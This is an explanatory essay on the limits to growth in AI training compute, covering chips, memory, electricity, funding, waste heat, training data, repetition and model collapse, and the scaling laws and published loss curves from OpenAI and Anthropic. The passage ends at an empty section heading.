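Epoch AI estimates that the length of leading training runs has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile. Suppose a developer must finish by a fixed date and keeps the same chips and methods throughout the run. Starting T years before the deadline gives T years of computing. But with each year of delay, the same money buys 1.35 times as much computing power, and better algorithms make that power three times as effective. Starting a year earlier therefore reduces the run's effective computing power by a factor of about 4.05. The total effective compute of the run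 is proportional to T/4.05^T, which is highest when T is 1/ln 4.05, or 8.6 months. A one-year run would achieve about 6% less than an 8.6-month run, and a two-year run less than half as much.

If the recent trend continues, training runs will reach this length around May 2027, with an uncertainty range of August 2025 to September 2029. Developers can partly avoid the limit by adding new chips during a run. Otherwise, once runs stop getting longer, all further growth in training compute has to come from more or better chips.

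The share of the world's chips used by one training run cannot grow for long either. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 study commissioned by Google DeepMind, estimated that one frontier training run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing power while it was running. If that share doubles every year, it reaches a ceiling c after log2(c/2.5%) years, which is 5.3 years for a ceiling of 100%. No developer could get every chip, and Epoch AI's 2024 study estimated that the largest run could use about 26% of them, with a range from 16% to 40%.

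The table starts from 2.5% in September 2025. In the last column, runs keep getting longer until May 2027, so until then the share has to grow by a factor of only 5/(2.5 × 1.4), or 1.43, a year.

| Share of the world's AI chips in one run | Date reached if runs stop lengthening at once | Date reached if runs lengthen until May 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | mid-2028 | early 2029 |
| 26% | early 2029 | late 2029 |
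| 40% | late 2029 | mid-2030 |
| 100% | early 2031 | late 2031 |

So the current gap between the two growth rates can probably last until about 2029 or 2030. These dates depend on chip supply continuing to grow by a factor of 2.5 a year. If installed computing power instead tripled every year, as it did in 2025, a run would reach the 26% mark about a year later than in the middle column.

Training compute would then grow only as fast as the chip supply. That would still multiply it about a hundredfold in five years, compared with 3,125-fold at the earlier rate.

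The companies' total compute has the same limit. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple it each year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five.

### The memory shortage of 2026

AI companies are also taking a growing share of the world's memory chips. Revenue from DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, was 369% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint reported in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. Shipments rose by only about 4%, so the average price rose about 4.5-fold.

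With so little extra memory available, AI data centres have expanded largely by taking supply from other buyers. *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026) reports that the largest manufacturers have moved capacity to the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips, and that the research firm IDC expects smartphone shipments to fall by 16.7% in 2026. The contract price of one common memory chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. The head of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, says AI servers and other business uses already take most DRAM output. If so, AI companies cannot get much more memory by outbidding phone makers, and further growth will depend mainly on new factories.

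A chip factory usually takes three to five years to build, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*. Herbst reports that new memory factories are expected to reach volume production in late 2027 or 2028. Team Group expects supply to match demand in the second half of 2028 at the earliest, and the manufacturer SK Hynix says the shortage will last until 2030. Both companies profit from high prices, so they have little reason to play down the shortage. Earlier memory booms ended when new factories opened, and Howell (2026) warns in *Beyond the Memory Cycle* that there could be overcapacity in the future. The shortage could easily slow the growth of AI computing for a year or two, but it is weak evidence of a lasting limit.

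### Electricity and the grid

*Scaling Intelligence*, which Epoch AI wrote with the Electric Power Research Institute, forecasts that the largest training run of 2030 will draw between 4 and 16 GW. The forecast divides the growth in training compute by the growth in energy efficiency and in run length, since both reduce the power needed at any one time. For example, if compute grows 4.5-fold a year, efficiency 1.4-fold and run length 1.15-fold, power grows 2.8-fold. This is an estimate of how much power developers will want, and it does not show whether anyone can supply the upper end of the range.

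Power stations cost much less than the chips they supply. Epoch AI put the cost of a gas-fired power station at about $900 per kilowatt, or $2,500 with equipment to capture its carbon dioxide, while enough H100s to use one kilowatt cost about $17,000. Gas and solar plants can take less than two years to build, and the United States added an average of 25 GW of gas power a year between 2000 and 2010.

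Connecting new power stations to the grid takes longer. A new transmission line typically takes about ten years, the average wait for a connection in America has reached five years, and delivery of a large transformer can take two. A company could finish a data centre years before the power station meant to supply it can deliver electricity through the grid. Generating power at the site avoids much of the wait, but existing plants have little uncommitted capacity, and new gas plants may need new pipelines. When Amazon arranged to buy up to 960 megawatts directly from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, two utilities tried to limit the deal to 300 megawatts, arguing that it avoided the costs of the shared grid.

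Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that American construction plans were probably sufficient for training runs of about 10 GW, and that energy was unlikely to stop compute from growing before 2030. In a survey they cite, forecasters' median estimate was that AI would use 7.4% of American electricity by the end of 2030. The industry was more cautious by October. Liu (2026) reports in *AI infrastructure faces four hurdles* that research firms at a semiconductor conference listed power and the grid, construction speed, immature technology and funding as obstacles that could slow expansion. Such delays would postpone large training runs by months or years but would not make them impossible.

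### Who pays for it

According to Epoch AI, the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. For the computing power of new chips to grow by a factor of 2.5 a year, spending therefore has to grow by about 68% a year. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending at close to this rate, by about 70% a year.

Total spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, which Epoch AI puts at almost 1% of the world's output. Four more years of growth at 68% a year would bring it to about $8 trillion in 2030. Once the leading companies have no more of other people's chips to take over, keeping up fourfold annual growth in compute would require spending to grow by a factor of about 2.7 a year, from $1 trillion in 2027 to $19 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI concludes that growth of this kind would be feasible only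 if AI began to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

The world's workers earn about $60 trillion a year, so software that could do a large part of their work would justify trillions in investment. Revenue is also growing fast at some AI companies. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. But capital spending already takes up most of the operating profits of the large cloud companies, and investors have to pay for chips before they know how much the next models will earn. Bengio and colleagues treat uncertainty about future investment as a major reason that AI capabilities in the coming years are hard to predict.

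Money looks like the most serious supply limit after about 2028. Factories and power lines can catch up with demand given enough time, but spending cannot grow much faster than the economy for long. Even if spending stopped growing, the stock of chips would keep growing for years, because companies would still be buying new and better ones.

### Twenty doublings

Epoch AI considers more than 100 GW of AI capacity worldwide plausible by 2030. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 million times 100 GW from the Sun, a difference of roughly 20 doublings. If money, factories and grid connections were no obstacle and AI's power use doubled every year, then by about 2050 AI would use as much power as the Earth absorbs from the Sun.

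Heat would become a problem sooner. Seen from space, the Earth's average temperature is about 255 kelvin. Because radiated heat rises with the fourth power of temperature, adding heat equal to a fraction f of the absorbed sunlight warms the planet by 255 × ((1 + f)^(1/4) − 1) degrees, before any climate feedbacks.

| Added heat, compared with absorbed sunlight | Doublings from 100 GW | Warming |
|---|---|---|
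| 1% | 13.6 | 0.6°C |
| 10% | 16.9 | 6°C |
| 100% | 20.2 | 48°C |

Warming goes from modest to catastrophic in fewer than four doublings, so the practical limit for computing powered by fossil fuels, fission or fusion on Earth is nearer 14 doublings than 20. Solar power adds little new heat, although dark panels absorb more sunlight than pale ground. It is limited by area, because the last doublings would require covering most of the planet with panels.

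Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate how long waste heat would take to bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water. The time is k/r, where r is the yearly growth rate of energy use and k is the natural logarithm of the ratio of energy use at the limit to energy use today. They find that k is about 10, which gives 1,000 years at 1% growth and 67 years at 15%. The 67-year figure is too alarming in one respect, because it applies the recent growth rate of data centres, which used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, to all of humanity's energy use from the start. Starting from 100 GW, growth at 15% would take about 63 years to add the first 1%. However, boiling is a very late limit to choose, because the planet would become unlivable for people long before then.

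More efficient chips would allow more computation for the same heat, but the gains, though large, are finite. Present chip technology might still improve roughly 260-fold, which is eight doublings, and reaching Landauer's limit would take about 23 doublings.

### Data centres in orbit

Some companies hope to escape the limits of the Earth's surface by putting data centres in space. On 25 November 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission authorised SpaceX to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, according to AFP's *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to 1 million orbital data-center satellites* (2026). The project is called Starmind. On 1 December, Nvidia unveiled Kyber Galaxy, a computing platform for the satellites, according to Wall's *The heart of Starmind* (2026). Each unit would contain 72 of Nvidia's Rubin processors, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Develops Orbital Kyber Galaxy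 System for SpaceX’s 2027 Launch* (2026) reports that the first is due to fly in 2027.

A satellite in a suitable orbit has sunlight almost all the time, doesn't need a grid connection and doesn't heat the Earth. But it needs the same scarce processors and memory as a data centre on the ground, plus a rocket, large radiators and chips that can work for years without repair. Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing, so free sunlight saves little money. The main attraction in the next few years would be avoiding the wait for power and permits.

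Canales (2026), in *Starmind*, expects at most a pilot fleet of orbital computing satellites. SpaceX aims to add 100 GW of orbital computing a year, which it says would take thousands of launches annually. Regulators have so far approved or cleared about 145 launches a year for Starship, the rocket that would carry the satellites. If "thousands" means 3,000, 145 launches would carry about 5 GW. SpaceX's licence requires it to have only one satellite in place by November 2033. Four independent cost models reviewed by Canales put computing in orbit at about one and a half to more than three times the cost on the ground. Canales used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that opposed the licence, but the launch figures don't depend on his judgement. Orbital computing is unlikely to relieve this decade's shortages. It matters more for the later doublings, when heat on the ground would become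 the binding limit.

Nachtrieb and Smith, one of whom works for the rocket company Blue Origin, regard collecting solar power in space as the obvious next step. The Sun's total output is about two billion times the sunlight that reaches the Earth, which would allow another 31 doublings. After that, growth would require other stars. If energy use grows by 15% a year, the occupied volume must grow at the same rate, so its radius must grow by 5% a year. Once the radius reached 20 light-years, the edge of the region would have to move outwards at the speed of light. A region that size produces only about 130 times as much starlight as the Sun. Beyond that radius, the available energy could grow no faster than the cube of time, however good the technology.

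## Can digital minds run out of data?

Training data was the hardest to estimate of the four constraints in Epoch AI's 2024 forecast. Manufacturers can build more chips and power stations when AI companies pay for them, but most of the text that language models learn from is text people wrote for each other. On present trends, developers will have used nearly all the suitable public text by about 2028. How much this matters depends on what else a digital mind can learn from.

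### Twenty tokens for every parameter

A larger model has more parameters, the numbers set during training, so it needs more text to set them well. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models to find how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and text. They found that the best amount of text doubles when model size doubles, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Most developers at the time used far less. DeepMind had trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60%.

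"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) estimates that a model with 1 trillion parameters needs 21.2 trillion tokens and 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP. A model ten times larger needs about ten times as much text (216 trillion tokens) and a hundred times as much compute. The amount of data needed therefore grows with the square root of compute. The training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030 would need about 820 trillion tokens.

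Developers now often train models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model on about 1,900 per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Many current models are also sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters for each token. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post from 2025, argues that such a model might do best with 240 tokens per active parameter. A run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP would then need 400 trillion tokens, about 3.5 times as many as under the 20-token rule. The post gets the figure of 240 by multiplying results from two separate studies, so it could easily be off by a factor of two.

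### How much human text there is

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) estimates the number of tokens of text in Google's index, which it puts at about 250 billion web pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text and a token takes up about 4 bytes, so the index holds roughly 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number raises the median estimate to 510 trillion.

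Much of this text is junk, and *Will we run out of data?* estimates that developers could use between 10% and 40% of it without making their models much worse. The paper then multiplies the usable amount by between three and five, because a model can read the same text several times. The middle of each range gives about 100 trillion distinct tokens, worth about 400 trillion with repetition. Epoch AI's companion article of the same title puts the total at about 300 trillion, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion.

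Training datasets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. Villalobos and colleagues combined that trend with a projection of compute and expected the largest datasets to match the stock in 2028, with an 80% chance that this would happen between 2026 and 2032. It would happen sooner if developers use more text than the 20-token rule requires.

The first version of the paper predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. Two findings pushed that date back. Carefully filtered web pages train models as well as books and scientific papers do, which made the stock of high-quality text about five times larger, and training on the same text more than once increased the effective stock by another factor of two to five. The amount of text had hardly changed, so both gains came from using it better.

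The end of 2026 falls within the predicted range. In 2025, Alibaba disclosed a dataset of 36 trillion tokens and Meta disclosed one of 40 trillion. If the largest datasets keep growing 2.7-fold a year, the rate that Epoch AI measured more recently, they will reach 300 trillion tokens in about two years, some time in 2027. If the stock is 1,000 trillion tokens, they will reach it little more than a year later. But the leading companies keep the size of their datasets secret, so outsiders can't tell how close they are to using up the stock.

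Companies could also look beyond public text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens, but using them all would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half and would seriously violate people's privacy. They put the stock of online video at the equivalent of 1,350 trillion tokens, though nobody knows how much a model learns about other subjects from a token of video. They also calculate that ten million people typing all day could produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. That's less than the industry now spends on chips and data centres, but text written to fill a quota would probably be poor.

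A developer with no new data could still train larger models on the same text. Epoch AI estimates that this could give gains equivalent to another hundredfold increase in compute before progress levels off.

### Reading the same text again

The allowance for repetition comes mainly from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained one model with 8.7 billion parameters on 178 billion distinct tokens, and another of the same size on four passes through 44 billion. The second model's error on new text was only 0.5% higher.

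The benefit fades with further passes. In the formula fitted to the results, R extra passes through a text are worth 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15)) passes through fresh text of the same length. Four passes in total are worth about 3.7 fresh ones, sixteen are worth about 10.5, and no number of passes is worth more than 16.

Real models can do worse than the formula predicts, because after too many passes they overfit, meaning they memorise the text and get worse at predicting anything else. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that a second pass is worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text, but that the best number of passes falls as models get larger, from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. With 500 million distinct tokens, their fitted formulas predict the best result from a model with 164 million parameters and about five passes.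 Beyond that, more compute makes the result worse, whether the developer uses it for a larger model or for more passes.

That ceiling depends on the training method, however. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied how good a model could get from 200 million tokens with unlimited compute. With standard methods, their models also began to overfit. They then increased weight decay, which discourages memorising by pulling every parameter towards zero, to as much as 30 times its usual strength. With this change, performance kept improving as the models got larger. Training several models separately and averaging their predictions helped further. The researchers estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to match the best result from combining the two techniques.

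The standard method already included repeated passes, so this gain would come on top of the repetition already counted in the 300 trillion figure. If compute grows fourfold a year, the need for data doubles each year, so a fivefold saving would postpone the shortage by more than two years. It is unclear whether the saving would hold at full scale, because Qwen3-8B's training text was 180,000 times as long as the text in Kim and colleagues' main experiments.

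Researchers disagree about the four-pass rule. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, predict that it holds only for models of about 3 billion parameters trained near the 20-token ratio, and that developers should repeat less when they have more text per parameter. Chai and Xiong, however, found that more training per parameter makes repetition less harmful. Chai and Xiong's result is probably more reliable, because they measured the value of repeated text directly, while Qin and colleagues inferred it from a fitted formula. But Qin and colleagues' largest model had 600 million parameters and Chai and Xiong's had about 2 billion, so applying either result to a trillion-parameter model is guesswork.

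### Text written by models

AI models produce plenty of text. OpenRouter alone carries 2 trillion tokens a day, and about a tenth of them are responses. That comes to some 73 trillion tokens of responses a year, nearly as much as all the usable text on the public web.

For *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained a second model on text the first had written, and continued for several generations. The writing got steadily worse. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

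When each generation of models trains on text produced by the previous one, rare content disappears first. If a word makes up one in a million tokens and each generation trains on a million tokens, there is a 37% chance that the next training text won't contain the word. Once the word is gone, no later model can recover it. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) calculates that the number of generations a word survives is roughly proportional to its frequency in the original text.

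In that experiment, each generation's text replaced the last. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with adding the new text to everything that came before, including the original. Their models had up to 125 million parameters and were trained on a collection of simple children's stories. Errors rose with every generation when new text replaced the old, but stayed level or fell when the old text was kept. The larger amount of text only partly explained this, because equally large datasets without the original stories still led to a slower decline.

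Other researchers had already shown, for a simple statistical model, that replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that if the data accumulate instead, the nth generation adds an error proportional to 1/n^2, so the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the error of the first generation. Keeping real data doesn't always prevent the decline completely, since one of their image generators slowly got worse even with the original pictures. But Shumailov and colleagues had found that retaining a tenth of the original text greatly reduced the damage. Developers have no reason to throw away their human text, so their models are unlikely to collapse.

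Developers want model-written text to improve the next model, not merely to avoid collapse. Qin and colleagues had a model rewrite each document up to 16 times, for example as questions and answers. Training on the rewrites helped small models, but they predict that it would do little for models with 7 billion parameters or more. The rewriting model had only 1.7 billion parameters, and a more capable model might well produce more useful text.

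### Practice with checkable answers

Model-written data is much more valuable when something can tell good attempts from bad ones. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from their rules and from games against itself, without studying human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports a chess match in which AlphaZero won 28 games against the leading program Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, calls AlphaZero the first program to show that one general design could be strong at all three games.

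Developers now train language models in a similar way. The model writes many attempts at a mathematics or programming problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful lines of reasoning more likely. This needs very little human data. Epoch AI cites an estimate that R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, generated trillions of tokens during its reasoning training from tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems.

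In 2025 it was unclear whether this practice created new abilities or only made existing ones more reliable. *Slowdown After 2028* describes a comparison of models before and after such training. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models solved more problems when given enough attempts, somewhere between 8 and 400. That same year, Epoch AI wrote that larger AI models had yet to show much improvement at some tasks, such as proving a substantial new theorem.

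Models have since produced proofs that no human text contained. One proof refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Another, which Genewein and colleagues mention, shows that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in a finite time. The companies haven't published enough to show how much of this ability came from practice and how much from pretraining. But an ability that a model shows only once in a billion attempts before practice is useless, so training that makes it dependable has practically the same effect as creating it.

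### What computation cannot add

Suppose a friend tosses 100 coins in another room and tells you how 60 of them landed. You could study those 60 results on the world's largest computer for a year, and your guesses about the other 40 would still be right only half the time.

The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, limits what a computer can learn about the world from a fixed set of data. Let X be a fact about the world, Y the available data, and Z anything a computer produces from Y without new data about the world. Then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y), where I(X; Y) is the number of bits of information Y contains about X. Processing can lose information about the world but can't add any, or as *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) puts it, "you cannot know what has been forgotten before you heard about it."

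AlphaZero got a great deal of knowledge out of rules that fit on a page. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the rules of chess already determine the best moves in every position. Somebody with unlimited computing power could work them all out and would learn nothing from AlphaZero's games. The theorem doesn't account for the computation needed to work things out, which limits every real machine. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure of how much an observer with limited computing power can learn from data, and by this measure computation can create new information.

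Computing power can replace new data when known rules or existing data already imply the answer, as in mathematics and games. Finding out which mutations a particular patient's tumour carries, or which fish live in an unexplored lake, requires observation because no known rule determines the answer.

Many scientific problems fall between chess, where a program can generate its own training data from the rules, and problems where the data must come from measurement. Quantum mechanics determines how a protein folds, so in principle a program could calculate the structure from known rules. In practice the exact calculation would take far too long, so Google DeepMind had to train AlphaFold on protein structures that biologists had measured over decades.

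Existing data can also imply things that nobody has noticed. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson read one set of papers reporting that fish oil makes blood less viscous and another reporting that patients with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, have unusually viscous blood. The two groups of researchers hardly cited each other. Swanson suggested treating the disorder with fish oil, and a small clinical trial later supported him. A model that has read every medical paper could probably find many more such connections, but somebody would still have to test them in trials.

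### Experiments run at the speed of the world

Genewein and colleagues think AI developers may get past the shortage of good data fairly smoothly by training AI systems on what they experience in simulations and in the real world. Simulations mainly provide practice, while contact with the real world also provides new facts. Villalobos and colleagues expect AI models will need this contact to know more about the world than humans do.

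A digital mind can't get new experimental data faster than the experiments produce it. Bacteria need time to divide and metal parts take years to corrode, however quickly a digital mind can analyse the results. If a laboratory alternates a month of experiments with a month of analysis, speeding up the analysis with AI can at most double the rate at which the laboratory learns. More laboratories can run more experiments at the same time, but they can't shorten a series in which each experiment depends on the result of the last. Epoch AI expects the physical parts of research to have advanced less than the digital parts by 2030. It pointed out in 2025 that any drug approved by 2030 was already in development.

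The usual reply is that a better scientist needs fewer experiments. Suppose that one of a million hypotheses is true and each test takes a month. Testing them one at a time would take about 42,000 years on average. If each experiment could rule out half of the remaining hypotheses, 20 months would be enough, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. Twenty is the minimum that can guarantee an answer from yes-or-no experiments, but an instrument that can distinguish a thousand outcomes could in theory find the answer in two experiments. Few real experiments divide the possibilities so neatly, and noisy experiments have to be repeated, but most research today is probably far from this limit.

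Simulation further reduces the number of physical experiments needed. Aircraft engineers test most wing designs on computers and build only the promising ones for the wind tunnel. This works because they know the laws of airflow well. A simulated drug trial is much less trustworthy, since it can't reveal a side effect that depends on a reaction nobody has discovered.

Neither method speeds up a slow process. Finding out whether a drug taken at 60 prevents dementia at 75 takes 15 years, unless doctors know an early sign, such as a protein in the blood, that reliably predicts the disease. Confirming that the sign is reliable also takes years of observation, although researchers can sometimes use frozen blood samples from people whose health they have already followed for decades.

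## How much does a larger training run improve a model?

Scaling laws are fitted formulas that predict a language model's error from its size, its training data and its compute. They show that larger training runs keep improving models, but halving the avoidable part of the error takes 50 to 90 times as much compute. The same increase in compute seems to improve a model much more when improvement is measured by the tasks the model can complete.

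The error in these formulas is the pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A researcher gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigns to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm. A probability of 25% gives a loss of 1.39, and a probability of 90% gives 0.11. The model's loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of these values over all the tokens in a test text.

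### The formulas of 2020 and 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell smoothly as a power law in model size, data and compute. When neither data nor model size limited performance, loss was proportional to C^(−0.050), where C is compute. Ten times as much compute therefore lowered the loss by 11%, whatever the starting amount. The number of layers and other details of a model's shape had little effect on the loss.

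The 2020 paper advised a developer with ten times as much compute to train a model about five times larger on only about twice as much text. In 2022, the experiments by Hoffmann and colleagues that led to the rule of 20 tokens per parameter overturned this advice. They also produced a new formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

The best fit was L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28, where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

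The second term is the loss from having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the loss from training on a finite amount of text. For Chinchilla, these terms are 0.08 and 0.16, which gives a total loss of 1.94. For Gopher, which was four times as large but was trained on about a fifth as much text, they are 0.05 and 0.25, for a total of 1.99. Gopher's extra parameters helped less than Chinchilla's extra text. Even with infinitely many parameters, Gopher's loss under the formula would be 1.94 if it were trained on the same text.

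No model can remove the first term, E, because text is never fully predictable. Someone who reads "my favourite colour is" can't know which colour comes next. A loss of 1.69 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about 5.4 equally likely tokens. E is the loss that the fitted curve approaches as N and D both go to infinity, and nobody has measured it directly.

### What it costs to halve the removable loss

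The removable loss is everything above E. For a given amount of compute, some division between parameters and text makes it as small as possible. At that division, the ratio of the second term to the third is the same for any compute budget, so halving the removable loss requires halving both terms.

Halving the term 406.4/N^0.34 requires a model (N) 2^(1/0.34), or 7.7, times as large. Halving 410.7/D^0.28 requires 2^(1/0.28), or 11.9, times as much training text (D). Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so halving both terms requires 7.7 × 11.9, or about 91, times as much compute.

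*Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered the original data points from a figure in the 2022 paper and refitted the formula. The refit gave E = 1.82 and exponents of 0.348 and 0.366, so halving the loss above E takes about 49 times as much compute, less than under the original fit. The refit is more credible. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, it gives a best ratio of about 16 tokens per parameter, close to the 2022 paper's own rule of 20, while the original constants give about 150. Besiroglu and colleagues also calculated that margins of error as narrow as the original ones would have required more than 600,000 training runs.

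| | 2022 constants | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to halve the removable loss | 91 times | 49 times |
| Time needed if compute grows fivefold a year | 2.8 years | 2.4 years |
| Time needed if compute grows 2.5-fold a year | 4.9 years | 4.2 years |
| Total loss of a 10^26 FLOP run | 1.80 | 1.88 |
| Total loss after halving the removable part | 1.74 | 1.85 |

The largest training runs have recently grown fivefold a year, while the supply of new chips has grown 2.5-fold a year. Starting from 10^26 FLOP, two halvings would require a run of 2 × 10^29 to 8 × 10^29 FLOP, which is at or above the size that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030. A third would require more than 10^31 FLOP, and delays inside the computers might prevent a run that large from finishing in time. The calculation assumes that the developer has enough fresh text for runs of these sizes.

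### Ord's scaling paradox

In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that the scaling laws behind the AI industry's enormous investments show very poor returns. With the exponent from 2020, halving the total loss would take 2^20 (about a million) times as much compute. Even in the more favourable refit, 49 times the compute lowers the total loss of a 10^26 FLOP run by less than 2%. On this reading, models have improved quickly mainly because companies kept multiplying the resources they used, and progress will slow when they can no longer do so.

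The usual reply is that small falls in loss have brought large gains in ability. Most tokens are easy to predict or don't matter much, so the average loss can hide an important change. Suppose one token in a thousand is the decisive step in an argument, and a better model raises the probability of the right step from 1% to 90%. The loss on that token falls by 4.5, but the average loss falls by only 0.0045, or about a quarter of one percent.

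By the same arithmetic, loss can also fall without making a model more useful, as when the model gets slightly better at guessing phone numbers and usernames. Ord is right about the resources needed to lower loss, but we can't tell from the loss formulas how useful a lower loss is. That requires evidence about what models with different losses can do, which the companies with the best models kept secret until recently.

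### The loss curves from OpenAI and Anthropic

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's internal loss measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November. He wanted AI developers to agree on common limits based partly on loss. He regards pretraining as training a compressor. When a model gives the right token a high probability, a computer can use the model to store the text in fewer bits, so predicting text better is the same as compressing it better.

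OpenAI tested the models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training data. Code is more predictable than ordinary text, so the losses are well below 1.69. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reached 0.761, and an unreleased model reached 0.732. GPT-3.5 could compress the code to 1.43 bits per token, and GPT-6.2 Astra can compress it to 1.10.

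This is good evidence for the reply to Ord. GPT-3.5 often failed at school mathematics, and Pachocki reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematical results. The loss had fallen by less than a quarter. But OpenAI had also changed much of what it does after pretraining, so the lower loss can't explain all of the improvement.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

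There are several possible reasons for the sudden change:

- **A backlog of improvements.** A forum user called gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of research all at once.
- **A change in how the models divide text.** Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for the new set of tokens that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. If a model cuts the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each one is harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model is just as good.
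- **Chance or error.** Mowshowitz also reports that Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI acknowledges the test set is small.

The backlog explanation seems the most likely, since OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. If so, the recent rate is a poor predictor of future rates. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the unreleased model of November 2026, the loss fell by an average of about 0.05 a year, a third of the recent rate.

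Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, also led the 2020 study. The values below come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
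| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

These numbers aren't comparable with OpenAI's, because the two companies use different test texts and divide text into tokens differently. Within Anthropic's series, the loss fell by about 0.018 a year until early 2025. From Mythos Preview to the unreleased model of November 2026, it fell at a rate of 0.043 a year. That looks like a clear acceleration, and the two earlier unreleased models fit it too. The acceleration may be somewhat exaggerated, because a released model such as Mythos Preview usually exists inside the company for a while before release.

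Both curves plot loss against time, so neither is a scaling law. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's loss plotted against training compute instead, which would show how much of the fall came from larger training runs. Anthropic has partly answered this for its own models. According to 机器之心, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. Better methods and data must therefore account for much of the recent fall in Anthropic's loss.

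### Models with the same loss and different abilities

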